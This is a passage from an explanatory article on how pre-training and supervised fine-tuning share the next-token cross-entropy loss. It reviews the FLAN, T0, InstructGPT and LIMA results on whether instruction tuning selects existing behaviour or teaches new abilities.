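# Next-token cross-entropy in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning: what changes when only the data changes

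## The loss that both training stages minimise

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers turn such a network into an assistant in stages. In *pre-training*, the first and by far the largest stage, they train it to predict each next piece of text in trillions of words of web pages, academic papers and code. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they continue training the same network on a much smaller set of chosen prompts and responses. When the prompts are instructions and the responses are good answers to them, SFT is also called *instruction tuning*, and it produces a model that does what a user asks.

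A base model and one trained further can respond differently to the same bare request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares two models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with people in the loop, began to explain the moon landing. Fortune (2022) described the same problem with GPT-3 on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

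InstructGPT's training also involved human ratings, so the pair does not isolate the effect of SFT. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, gives a small example that uses SFT alone. After SFT, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters is asked "What is the capital of France?" and told to answer in one word. It replies that the capital of France is Paris, which answers the question but ignores the one-word limit. A base model given only the question may also answer it, or it may continue with a second quiz question.

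Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually minimise the same loss, next-token cross-entropy. The tutorial part of *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says that SFT "is no different from pre-training", which is nearly right as a description of the formula. The difference in behaviour must then come mostly from the data. Researchers agree about the loss but disagree about what the small second data set does. It may pick out behaviour that the base model already had, add abilities that it lacked, or just be the last part of one long training run whose data change over time.

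### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model reads and predicts text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare ones are split into several. The models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of fully open models led by the Allen Institute for AI, use a vocabulary derived from OpenAI's cl100k, which has roughly 100,000 entries. So at every position in a text, the network outputs about 100,000 probabilities that sum to one.

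These next-token probabilities are enough to give the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. This factorisation is exact for any probability distribution over texts, so a network that predicts next tokens is also a model of entire documents, and sampling from it one token at a time produces new documents.

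The product gets absurdly small. A page of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability $10^{-1000}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign and dividing by the number of tokens gives the *cross-entropy loss*, also called the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Training uses gradient descent to lower the average of this loss over many texts.

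Suppose that after "What is the capital of France?" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.27. (The figure is invented but plausible, since web text follows questions with many things other than answers.) If "Paris" is the next token, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The loss would be 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.001. A network that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over $V$ tokens would have a loss of $\ln V$ on any text, which is 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses $\ln V$ as its uninformed baseline.

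Pre-training needs no manual labels because, as Sebastian Raschka explains, each token in the text is the target for the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens always come from the real text, so if the model predicts the wrong token at position 50, it still predicts position 51 from what the author wrote.

### What the best possible model does

How low can the loss go? Write $P$ for the distribution that the data come from and $Q$ for the model's distribution. The expected loss on a text splits into two parts:

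$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\log Q(x)\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\log P(x)\right]}_{H(P)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives this decomposition by adding and subtracting $\log P(x)$. The first term is the *entropy* of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on the model. The second term is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from data to model, which is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$.

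The loss has a floor, which a model reaches by reproducing the distribution of its data. More parameters and more data reduce only the part of the loss above this floor, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) stresses. According to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), we can't tell how much of the loss on a single word is inherent and how much is due to model error unless we ask human writers what they might have put there.

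The floor depends on how much context is available for the prediction. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, using the losses of well-trained small models as upper bounds. The entropy fell towards a limiting value as $n$ grew. The gap shrank roughly as $n^{-0.325}$ on a collection of simple stories and as $n^{-0.265}$ on Wikipedia articles, so each doubling of the context removed about a fifth of the remaining gap on the stories and a sixth on Wikipedia. A prompt is also context, and it narrows down what can come next in the response.

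Changing the data moves the minimum of the loss even though the formula stays the same. Suppose that "Paris" follows the question about France in 27 per cent of cases in the pre-training corpus. If we group all the alternatives together, the entropy at this position is 0.58 nats. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.27 and also matches the alternatives has a KL divergence of zero, so it cannot be improved. On a data set where every such question is answered "Paris", the entropy is zero and the same model, with the same weights, has a KL divergence of 1.31 nats, all of it removable. The loss is now lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1.

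In SFT, the target is therefore whatever wrote the responses, which is now often another model. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used QwQ-32B to write much of the mathematics and code data and DeepSeek R1 to write many of the chat responses. A model that fit those data perfectly would imitate QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 on those kinds of prompt, including the errors that filtering missed.

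The split into entropy and KL divergence applies to the distribution behind the data, but training uses a finite sample from it. If that sample has one response per prompt, a model reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing each response word for word. This matters more for SFT than for pre-training, because SFT runs commonly repeat the whole dataset, while pre-training passes over most of its text once or a few times. Ettinger and colleagues stop SFT after two passes to avoid overfitting.

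### The push on each token

The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, the *logit* $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Put this into the loss for one observed token $y$ and it becomes $-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

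that is, predicted probability minus 1 for the observed token, and predicted probability minus 0 for every other. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) states the formula for SFT, and nothing in it is peculiar to SFT.

In the example, the gradient on the score of "Paris" is $0.27-1=-0.73$, so gradient descent raises that score. Suppose the other candidates are "The" at 0.20, a line break at 0.15, and thousands of tokens that share the remaining 0.38. Their gradients are positive and equal to their probabilities, so the scores of the most likely ones fall the most. If we could subtract the full gradient from the scores directly, the probability of "Paris" would rise from 0.27 to 0.45, while "The" would drop to 0.13 and the line break to 0.10. "The" becomes less likely because the probabilities must sum to one, even though the data never marked it as wrong. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes this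 point when contrasting cross-entropy with methods that explicitly penalise bad outputs.

A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 has a gradient of $-0.01$, 1/73 of the gradient for "Paris", so the model learns almost nothing from it. The "of" in "the capital of France" is probably such a token for any trained model. A token predicted with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats and a gradient of $-0.999$. At lower probabilities the loss keeps growing, but the gradient never goes past $-1$.

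The gradient also explains why pre-training can settle at a probability of 0.27 for "Paris". Out of 100 occurrences of the question in the corpus, 27 continue with "Paris", and each of these pushes the score for "Paris" up with a gradient of size 0.73. The other 73 each push it down with a gradient of size 0.27. The two totals are equal, so the score stays where it is. In general, the average gradient is the model's probability minus the data's. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) turns this into a method for finding the target that any given loss implies. When SFT supplies 100 examples that all continue with "Paris", none of them pushes the score down, so the probability rises until it is close to 1.

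Training adjusts scores by changing the model's weights, which also produce the scores in every other context. An update from the question about France can therefore shift the answer to a question about Spain, or the probability that a reply begins with an answer at all. The arithmetic for one token gives only the direction of the push at that token.

### A document and a chat example, token by token

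A pre-training document might consist of one sentence, "Paris is the capital of France." A tokenizer might split it into seven tokens, the six words and the full stop, and add a marker for the end of the document. The model predicts "is" from "Paris", then "the" from "Paris is", and so on to the end marker. All predictions count equally in the loss. In practice, developers join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of a fixed length. The main pre-training of Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), an open model with 3 billion parameters, used sequences of 4,096 tokens.

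An SFT example is also a single sequence of tokens. A *chat template* makes it look like a conversation by adding a fixed set of markers that show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of open instruction data sets, puts one special marker before each user message, another before each response, and a third at the end of each response. After training, the software stops generating when the model produces this third marker. Templates can also include other text, such as SmolLM3's default system message and its section for the date, the model's knowledge cut-off and whether it should reason at length.

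In such a template the question about France takes up twelve tokens.

| Position | Token | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the user's turn | 0 |
| 2–8 | What / is / the / capital / of / France / ? | 0 |
| 9 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | 0 |
| 10 | Paris | 1 |
| 11 | . | 1 |
| 12 | marker that ends the response | 1 |

The column of weights is the *loss mask*, which decides for each token whether it counts. With $m_t$ for the weight at position $t$, the loss becomes

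$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t},\qquad m_t\in\{0,1\}$$

Wang and colleagues write the loss as a sum without the denominator. Setting every $m_t$ to 1 gives back the pre-training loss. The nine tokens with weight 0 stay in the sequence, and the model still conditions on them when it predicts "Paris", but its predictions of the question don't add to the loss.

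The share of tokens that the mask removes varies widely between data sets. In FLAN V2, a collection derived from older language-processing benchmarks and used by Wang and colleagues, the average prompt was 356 tokens long and the average response 31, so a response-only mask keeps about 8 per cent. In ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with chatbots, the averages were 71 and 358, so the mask keeps about 83 per cent. Masking is a convention and not part of the definition of SFT. Hugging Face's library counts only the response by default when the data are pairs of prompt and completion, but for whole conversations the user has to switch that restriction on. SmolLM3's developers masked both the user's turns and the results returned by tools.

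### How much data each stage uses

Few developers publish full counts for both stages, but those of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 do.

| Model | Pre-training tokens | SFT tokens | Pre-training tokens per SFT token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 5.93 trillion | 45.4 billion | about 130 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 5.93 trillion | 3.4 billion | about 1,700 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 trillion | 1.8 billion | about 6,200 |

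SmolLM3 went through its SFT data four times, for a total of about 8 billion tokens by Hugging Face's count, which lowers its ratio to 1,400. Olmo 3 Instruct started SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so it had already trained on that stage's 45.4 billion tokens. Both families also trained on curated data in intermediate phases between the main run and SFT, and the largest of these phases for Olmo 3 7B used 100 billion tokens. Even with these qualifications, SFT makes up less than 1 per cent of the whole in every row.

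The gap is just as wide in numbers of examples. Olmo 3's pre-training mix contains 3.87 billion documents, with three quarters of its tokens from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code. The SFT sets contain 2,268,468 examples for Think and 2,152,112 for Instruct. The Think set has thirteen times as many tokens for about the same number of examples because it includes long written-out reasoning. A worked mathematical solution can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while a chat answer may be a few hundred.

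In practice, the training settings change as well as the data and the mask. For the 7B model, Ettinger and colleagues pre-trained with batches of about 4 million tokens and a peak learning rate (the size of each step) of $3\times10^{-4}$. For SFT they used batches of 1 million tokens and learning rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ for Think and $8\times10^{-5}$ for Instruct. These settings affect how far and how fast the weights move, but the data still determine where the loss is lowest. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after SFT, has a different objective, which is to maximise the expected reward of responses that the model generates itself.

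## How instruction data turns a text predictor into an instruction follower

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) argued that a good enough text predictor could, in principle, learn tasks without supervised training. They also introduced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their argument started from the fact that language can describe a task as well as its input and output, so a translation example can be written as a single sequence: the words "translate to french", an English text, and the same text in French.

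Supervised training on such sequences computes the loss only on the output, as SFT does with a response-only loss mask. The supervised objective is therefore the language-modelling objective "only evaluated on a subset of the sequence". Radford and colleagues conclude that the global minimum of the language-modelling objective is also a global minimum of the supervised objective.

A model flexible enough to match the data's probabilities at every position minimises the loss at all of them, including the output positions. But a model that has learned only to produce the French outputs may predict the English sentences badly, because the supervised loss excludes those predictions.

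Radford and colleagues call this a "slightly toy setting" and name one practical obstacle, that training may not get close to the minimum. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

A second condition, which matters more for SFT, is that both losses must run over the same sequences. But in practice, developers pre-train on web text and fine-tune on different data.

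### One question in two data sets

The best possible predictor of web text continues a question with whatever would follow it on the web, which may not be an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, includes examples from GPT-3. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. Given a piece of code and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 wrote four options labelled A to D, as in an exam. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not select among the outputs. Neither continuation is a mistake as a prediction of web text, since lists of writing prompts and exam papers both exist.

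Each loss is lowest when the model matches the data set used to compute it, so one model can be optimal for both data sets only if they have the same next-token distribution after every prefix they share.

Some pre-training text already resembles instruction data. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, point out that many websites just list trivia questions with their answers, which is effectively supervised data for question answering. They suspect that such pages explain much of what base models can do without examples.

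In the invented example of the question about France, the answer is "Paris" 27 per cent of the time in the web text and 100 per cent of the time in the SFT set, so no single probability minimises both losses. If the question occurred 1,000 times in the web text and 100 times in the SFT set, and a developer shuffled the two together, the probability that minimises the combined loss would be $(270+100)/1100$, or about 0.34. Developers usually run SFT after pre-training, so only the SFT set contributes to the loss at that stage.

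A chat template avoids the conflict. Its markers are rare on the web, so web text provides almost no evidence about what follows a question placed between them. One model can then minimise both losses by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.27 after the bare question and nearly 1 after the same question inside the template. The markers indicate which of two behaviours comes next, as "translate to french" does in GPT-2's toy setting.

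This argument shows only that such a model exists. Every SFT example contains the template, so the SFT loss does not keep the prediction after a bare question at 0.27. Both predictions come from the same weights, so an update that raises the probability of "Paris" inside the template will probably raise it outside too.

### A base model as a mixture of document types

Where does a figure like 0.27 come from? A question on the web may belong to a quiz page with answers, a list of questions without them, an exam paper or a forum thread that nobody replied to. Write $k$ for the type of document. The law of total probability gives

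$$p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{question})=\sum_k p(k\mid\text{question})\;p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{question},k)$$

The first factor is the probability of a document type given the text so far, and the second is the probability of the next token if the document is of that type. The equation is exact if every document in the corpus has a type. A perfect predictor of the corpus must therefore output the same probabilities as a reader who first works out the document's type and then predicts the next token accordingly.

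Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this equation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain *in-context learning*, a base model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In their example, the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". They argue that the examples make the text likely to follow the pattern of encyclopaedia biographies, where a nationality comes after a name. They call the hidden variable a *concept*.

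Their proof works by comparing concepts. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the examples and $\theta$ any rival. After $n$ examples, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the rival as

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

If each example is about half as likely under the rival, $r_n$ is about $-0.7$, and ten examples cut the rival's odds by a factor of roughly 1,000. With enough examples, only $\theta^*$ has any weight left, and the model predicts as if it had selected that concept.

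The difficulty is that prompts of this kind don't look like real documents. In a biography, the word "German" is followed by an occupation, but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still becomes the most probable if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from these unnatural joins. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence.

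The proof makes the strong assumptions that the training text comes from a mixture of *hidden Markov models*, simple generators that move at random between hidden states and emit a token from each one, and that the language model fits this text exactly. Xie and colleagues then tested the idea on small networks and synthetic data, with 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens and five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or random transitions between tokens, and when prompts came from concepts absent from training.

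One of their results falls outside the theory, which derives everything from a perfect fit to the data and so cannot explain why two models with equal loss would behave differently. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, networks with 12 and 16 layers reached the same validation loss of 1.33, but their in-context accuracies were 81 and 85 per cent. The intervals overlap, but larger networks also did better in most of the other comparisons.

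Xie and colleagues call their work a first step, and later papers have often adopted its setting as a premise. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) also assumes that the pre-training corpus is a mixture of hidden Markov models. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the general account as a "prominent theory" and uses it to design synthetic training data. Neither use tests whether the account carries over to a real model trained on the web.

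The evidence from real models is looser and concerns behaviour. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:", a web abbreviation that often introduces a summary, to the end of news articles. GPT-2's continuations then scored 21.40 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 15.03 without the hint. The hint changed the type of text GPT-2 wrote but did not make it good at summarizing, since three random sentences from the article scored 20.98. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 answered the question about code about half the time, as a model would if it gave documents with answers roughly half the weight.

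The equation describes the output of an ideal predictor, and a real network could produce similar probabilities without computing the two factors separately. The mixture account is best treated as a well-motivated way to model base models. It has been proved in a simplified setting and is consistent with how GPT-2 and GPT-3 behaved.

### What a shift in the mixture can achieve

Suppose that a question like the one about France appears in a text that gives answers with probability 0.3, and that in such a text "Paris" comes next with probability 0.9. Ignore the small chance of "Paris" in other kinds of text. The product is the familiar 0.27, and the loss splits into two parts:

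$$-\ln 0.27=-\ln 0.3-\ln 0.9=1.20+0.11=1.31\text{ nats}$$

So 1.20 of the 1.31 nats come from uncertainty about whether an answer follows. If the first factor rises to 0.98 and the second stays the same, "Paris" gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13 nats. The model behaves quite differently, although its predictions about France within texts that give answers have not changed.

Take a second model that lacks the fact and gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.01 when an answer is due.

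| Model | Text gives an answer | "Paris", if it does | "Paris" overall | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fact, before the shift | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Has the fact, after the shift | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Lacks the fact, before the shift | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 5.81 |
| Lacks the fact, after the shift | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0098 | 4.63 |

Even if the second model assigned probability 1 to an answer coming next, its loss could not drop below $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6 nats. Training can lower the loss further only by changing the second factor, which is the model's prediction about France. Fine-tuning *selects* when it shifts weight between types of text that the model can already produce, and it *teaches* when it changes the predictions within a type.

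Whether training selects or teaches depends on what the model learned in pre-training, since the loss is the same in both cases. If each factor had its own logit, the gradient from the previous section (predicted probability minus 1) would apply to each. For the model that has the fact, the gradient would be $-0.7$ for "an answer follows" and $-0.1$ for "the answer is Paris", so training would mostly select. For the model that lacks it, the gradients would be $-0.7$ and $-0.99$, so training would also teach the fact.

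Ten thousand SFT examples about ten thousand different facts all raise the probability that the model answers a question, whereas each fact is reinforced only by its own example. If real networks generalize the tendency to answer across questions in this way, a small data set should be enough to turn a text predictor into a question answerer, but far too small to teach it many facts.

The distinction depends on how finely we divide the types of text. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01 across all texts with answers, but 0.9 in texts by competent geographers, a type to which it assigns little weight. The floor of 4.6 nats then disappears, because putting more weight on that type lowers the loss further. If every possible text is its own type, any change in the model's probabilities is a change in these weights, and nothing counts as teaching. The claim that fine-tuning selects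 therefore needs a limit on what counts as a type. A practical limit is to count only behaviour that someone can get from the base model with a suitable prompt. The most informative baseline is then the prompted base model, and the early experiments on instruction data included some comparisons with it.

### FLAN and T0: instructions for tasks outside the training data

Google published the first of these experiments in September 2021, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing language-processing data sets, rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each data set, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Some templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging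 one. Training took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens including prompts. The pre-training corpus was about ten thousand times as large, at 2.49 trillion tokens.

The experiment was informative because Wei and colleagues tested each model on a type of task left out of its fine-tuning data. They sorted the data sets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, reading comprehension and *natural language inference* (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test a cluster, they fine-tuned a separate model on the others. For the inference test, they also removed the paraphrase data, because the two tasks are so similar.

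FLAN did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets when both models received only a description of the task. On 10 data sets, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 also received worked examples. Those counts use the best of FLAN's templates for each data set, and the two models also differ in their pre-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Comparing FLAN with its own base model isolates that effect better, and there instruction tuning improved performance on most data sets, often by a large margin.

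Three follow-up experiments bear on why this worked:

- *Number of clusters.* Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and trained on one, then two, and so on up to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with nearly every addition (sentiment analysis contributed little) and had not levelled off at seven.
- *Wording of the task.* They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and data set in front of each input. Both did much worse on held-out tasks than the version with natural instructions, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself.
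- *Model size.* At 68 and 137 billion parameters, instruction tuning helped on held-out tasks. At 8 billion and below, it made the models worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the whole capacity of the smaller models.

The mixture account also explains another of FLAN's results fairly well. FLAN beat its base model on just three of the seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference that only required finishing a sentence or paragraph. The prompts in these tests already make it clear that a continuation comes next, so the first factor is close to 1 and instruction tuning can barely raise it. The gains were large on tasks such as inference and translation, where the base model could easily continue the prompt as some other kind of text.

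Because FLAN was tested on held-out clusters, its results cannot be explained by practice on the tested task. Practice on related tasks could still have helped. Reading comprehension and inference, for example, both require close comparison of statements, so practice at one might improve the other. Wei and colleagues admit that their division into clusters is partly subjective. They also found that worked examples in the prompt improved FLAN further on every cluster, most of all where the output was long or complicated, so the instruction alone did not give the model all the information it needed about the expected output.

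A month later, a large international collaboration released T0, whose results cast doubt on the finding about model size. Webson and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on a similar mixture and held out four types of task. T0 equalled or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out data sets despite being about sixteen times smaller. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved, although FLAN's method hurt performance at that size. Webson and colleagues suspect that two differences explain the conflicting results. Their base model had learned to fill in gaps in text before it learned to continue it, and their prompts, written by 36 contributors, varied more in length and style. Using several prompts per data set instead of one raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out data sets.

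T0 also provides the clearest case of instructions lowering performance. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short description, T0's median accuracy was 33.65 per cent with instructions in the prompt. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions and left only the text to continue, accuracy rose to 57.93 per cent. The weights were the same in both runs, so they already encoded the knowledge needed for the higher score, and the wording of the prompt kept T0 from using it. A similar change on Winogrande, a test of pronoun reference, made no substantial difference.

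### The supervised stage of InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 learned from academic benchmarks, whose outputs are often a single label or a short phrase. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that could respond to the prompts OpenAI's customers typed. They hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to roughly 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. They then used comparisons between outputs to train a model that predicts human preferences, and optimised the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred InstructGPT over GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but that result is for the model after reinforcement learning.

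Contractors rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prefix of worked examples, then the SFT model, and finally the model after reinforcement learning. Two of the researchers had competed for an hour each to write the best prefix. The prefix brought out a good deal of instruction-following without changing the weights, which is selection in the strict sense used earlier. SFT brought out more, but it is unclear why. Its 13,000 examples may select more reliably than a short prefix, or they may have taught GPT-3 something about answering customers that no prefix could supply.

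The content of the data mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's collection, and separately on about a million from T0's. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix. But the contractors preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model only 29.8 per cent of the time, and the T0 version only 26.8 per cent. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent, so a model trained on benchmark answers had learned to follow instructions but gave the wrong kind of response. The test favoured OpenAI's own data, because its prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, although from different customers.

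Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training, or about 0.13 per cent.

SFT may also make a model worse at plain text prediction. In a separate test, the contractors judged how models responded to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text fragments for measuring toxic output. They rated the SFT model's outputs as the least toxic, but also as the worst continuations of the prompts, and liked them least overall. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the responses were very short or degenerate. A model trained to answer requests may well respond oddly to a fragment that contains none, as we should expect if SFT also changes predictions for text its data don't cover.

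Ouyang and colleagues made 16 training passes through the SFT data. The loss on held-out responses was already getting worse after the first pass, yet further passes improved both the human ratings and the preference model's scores. Cross-entropy on a held-out response measures how well a model predicts one contractor's exact words. A model that grows confident in its own phrasing therefore has a high loss on other wordings of the same answer, even though readers may find its responses better than before. That would explain why the loss and the ratings diverged, though Ouyang and colleagues do not test the explanation. They chose which version of the SFT model to keep by the preference model's score rather than the loss used to train it.

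## The view that fine-tuning selects behaviour the model already has

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known statement of the selection view, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pre-training, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when replying to users. *Alignment* here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including both SFT and reinforcement learning. In terms of the mixture account, fine-tuning would shift weight between types of text and leave the predictions within each type almost unchanged.

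If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction. The hypothesis itself is harder to test because its key terms, "knowledge" and "capabilities", lack precise definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the later dispute to this problem and restates the hypothesis using a quantity measured in bits.

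### LIMA: a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. (The SFT set of Olmo 3 Instruct is roughly 4,500 times as large.) They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary and the responses to share one style, so they discarded Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

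They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, for 15 passes over these data, using the ordinary SFT loss and no reinforcement learning. They chose by hand which checkpoint to keep, because the loss on held-out text poorly predicted the quality of the responses.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. All these systems date from April 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

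The fifth comparison is a better test of the hypothesis, because both models started from LLaMA 65B. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the other model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written examples, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. So 52 times as many examples did not produce a better assistant. But the two sets also differ in the quality and style of their responses, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

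Zhou and colleagues tried to separate them by training a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on various sets of 2,000 or more examples. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6. Stack Exchange data, with varied questions, gave significantly better results than wikiHow data, where every prompt asks how to do something. Removing the filters for quality and style from the Stack Exchange data lowered the grade by half a point, but using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not improve it.

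We should expect this plateau if the examples mainly teach the model that a helpful answer follows a request. Once the model gives that a probability of 0.98, the gradient on it is only $-0.02$, and further examples of the same kind hardly change it. Another explanation, less favourable to this view, is that the extra data did improve the answers, but in ways that ChatGPT's grades did not reflect.

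None of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples had more than one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had learned this in pre-training. The test consisted of only ten conversations, but such a large drop in failures is unlikely to be due to chance.

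LIMA did not need a training example of every kind of request. Of the 50 test prompts that the researchers analysed by hand, 43 had a training example with a somewhat similar format, so they put together 20 prompts that had none, including a request for a stand-up routine and an order for a pizza. LIMA failed on 4 of these 20, compared with 6 of the original 50. The samples are too small to show whether the difference in failure rates is real.

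LIMA does not compare its fine-tuned model with the base model given a good prompt. If fine-tuning supplies only the format, a prompt that demonstrates the format should achieve nearly as much.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, but first they looked at where a tuned model and its base model differ. They generated the tuned model's response to a question, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they then gave the base model the question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position *unshifted* if the base model ranked this token first, *marginal* if second or third, and *shifted* if lower.

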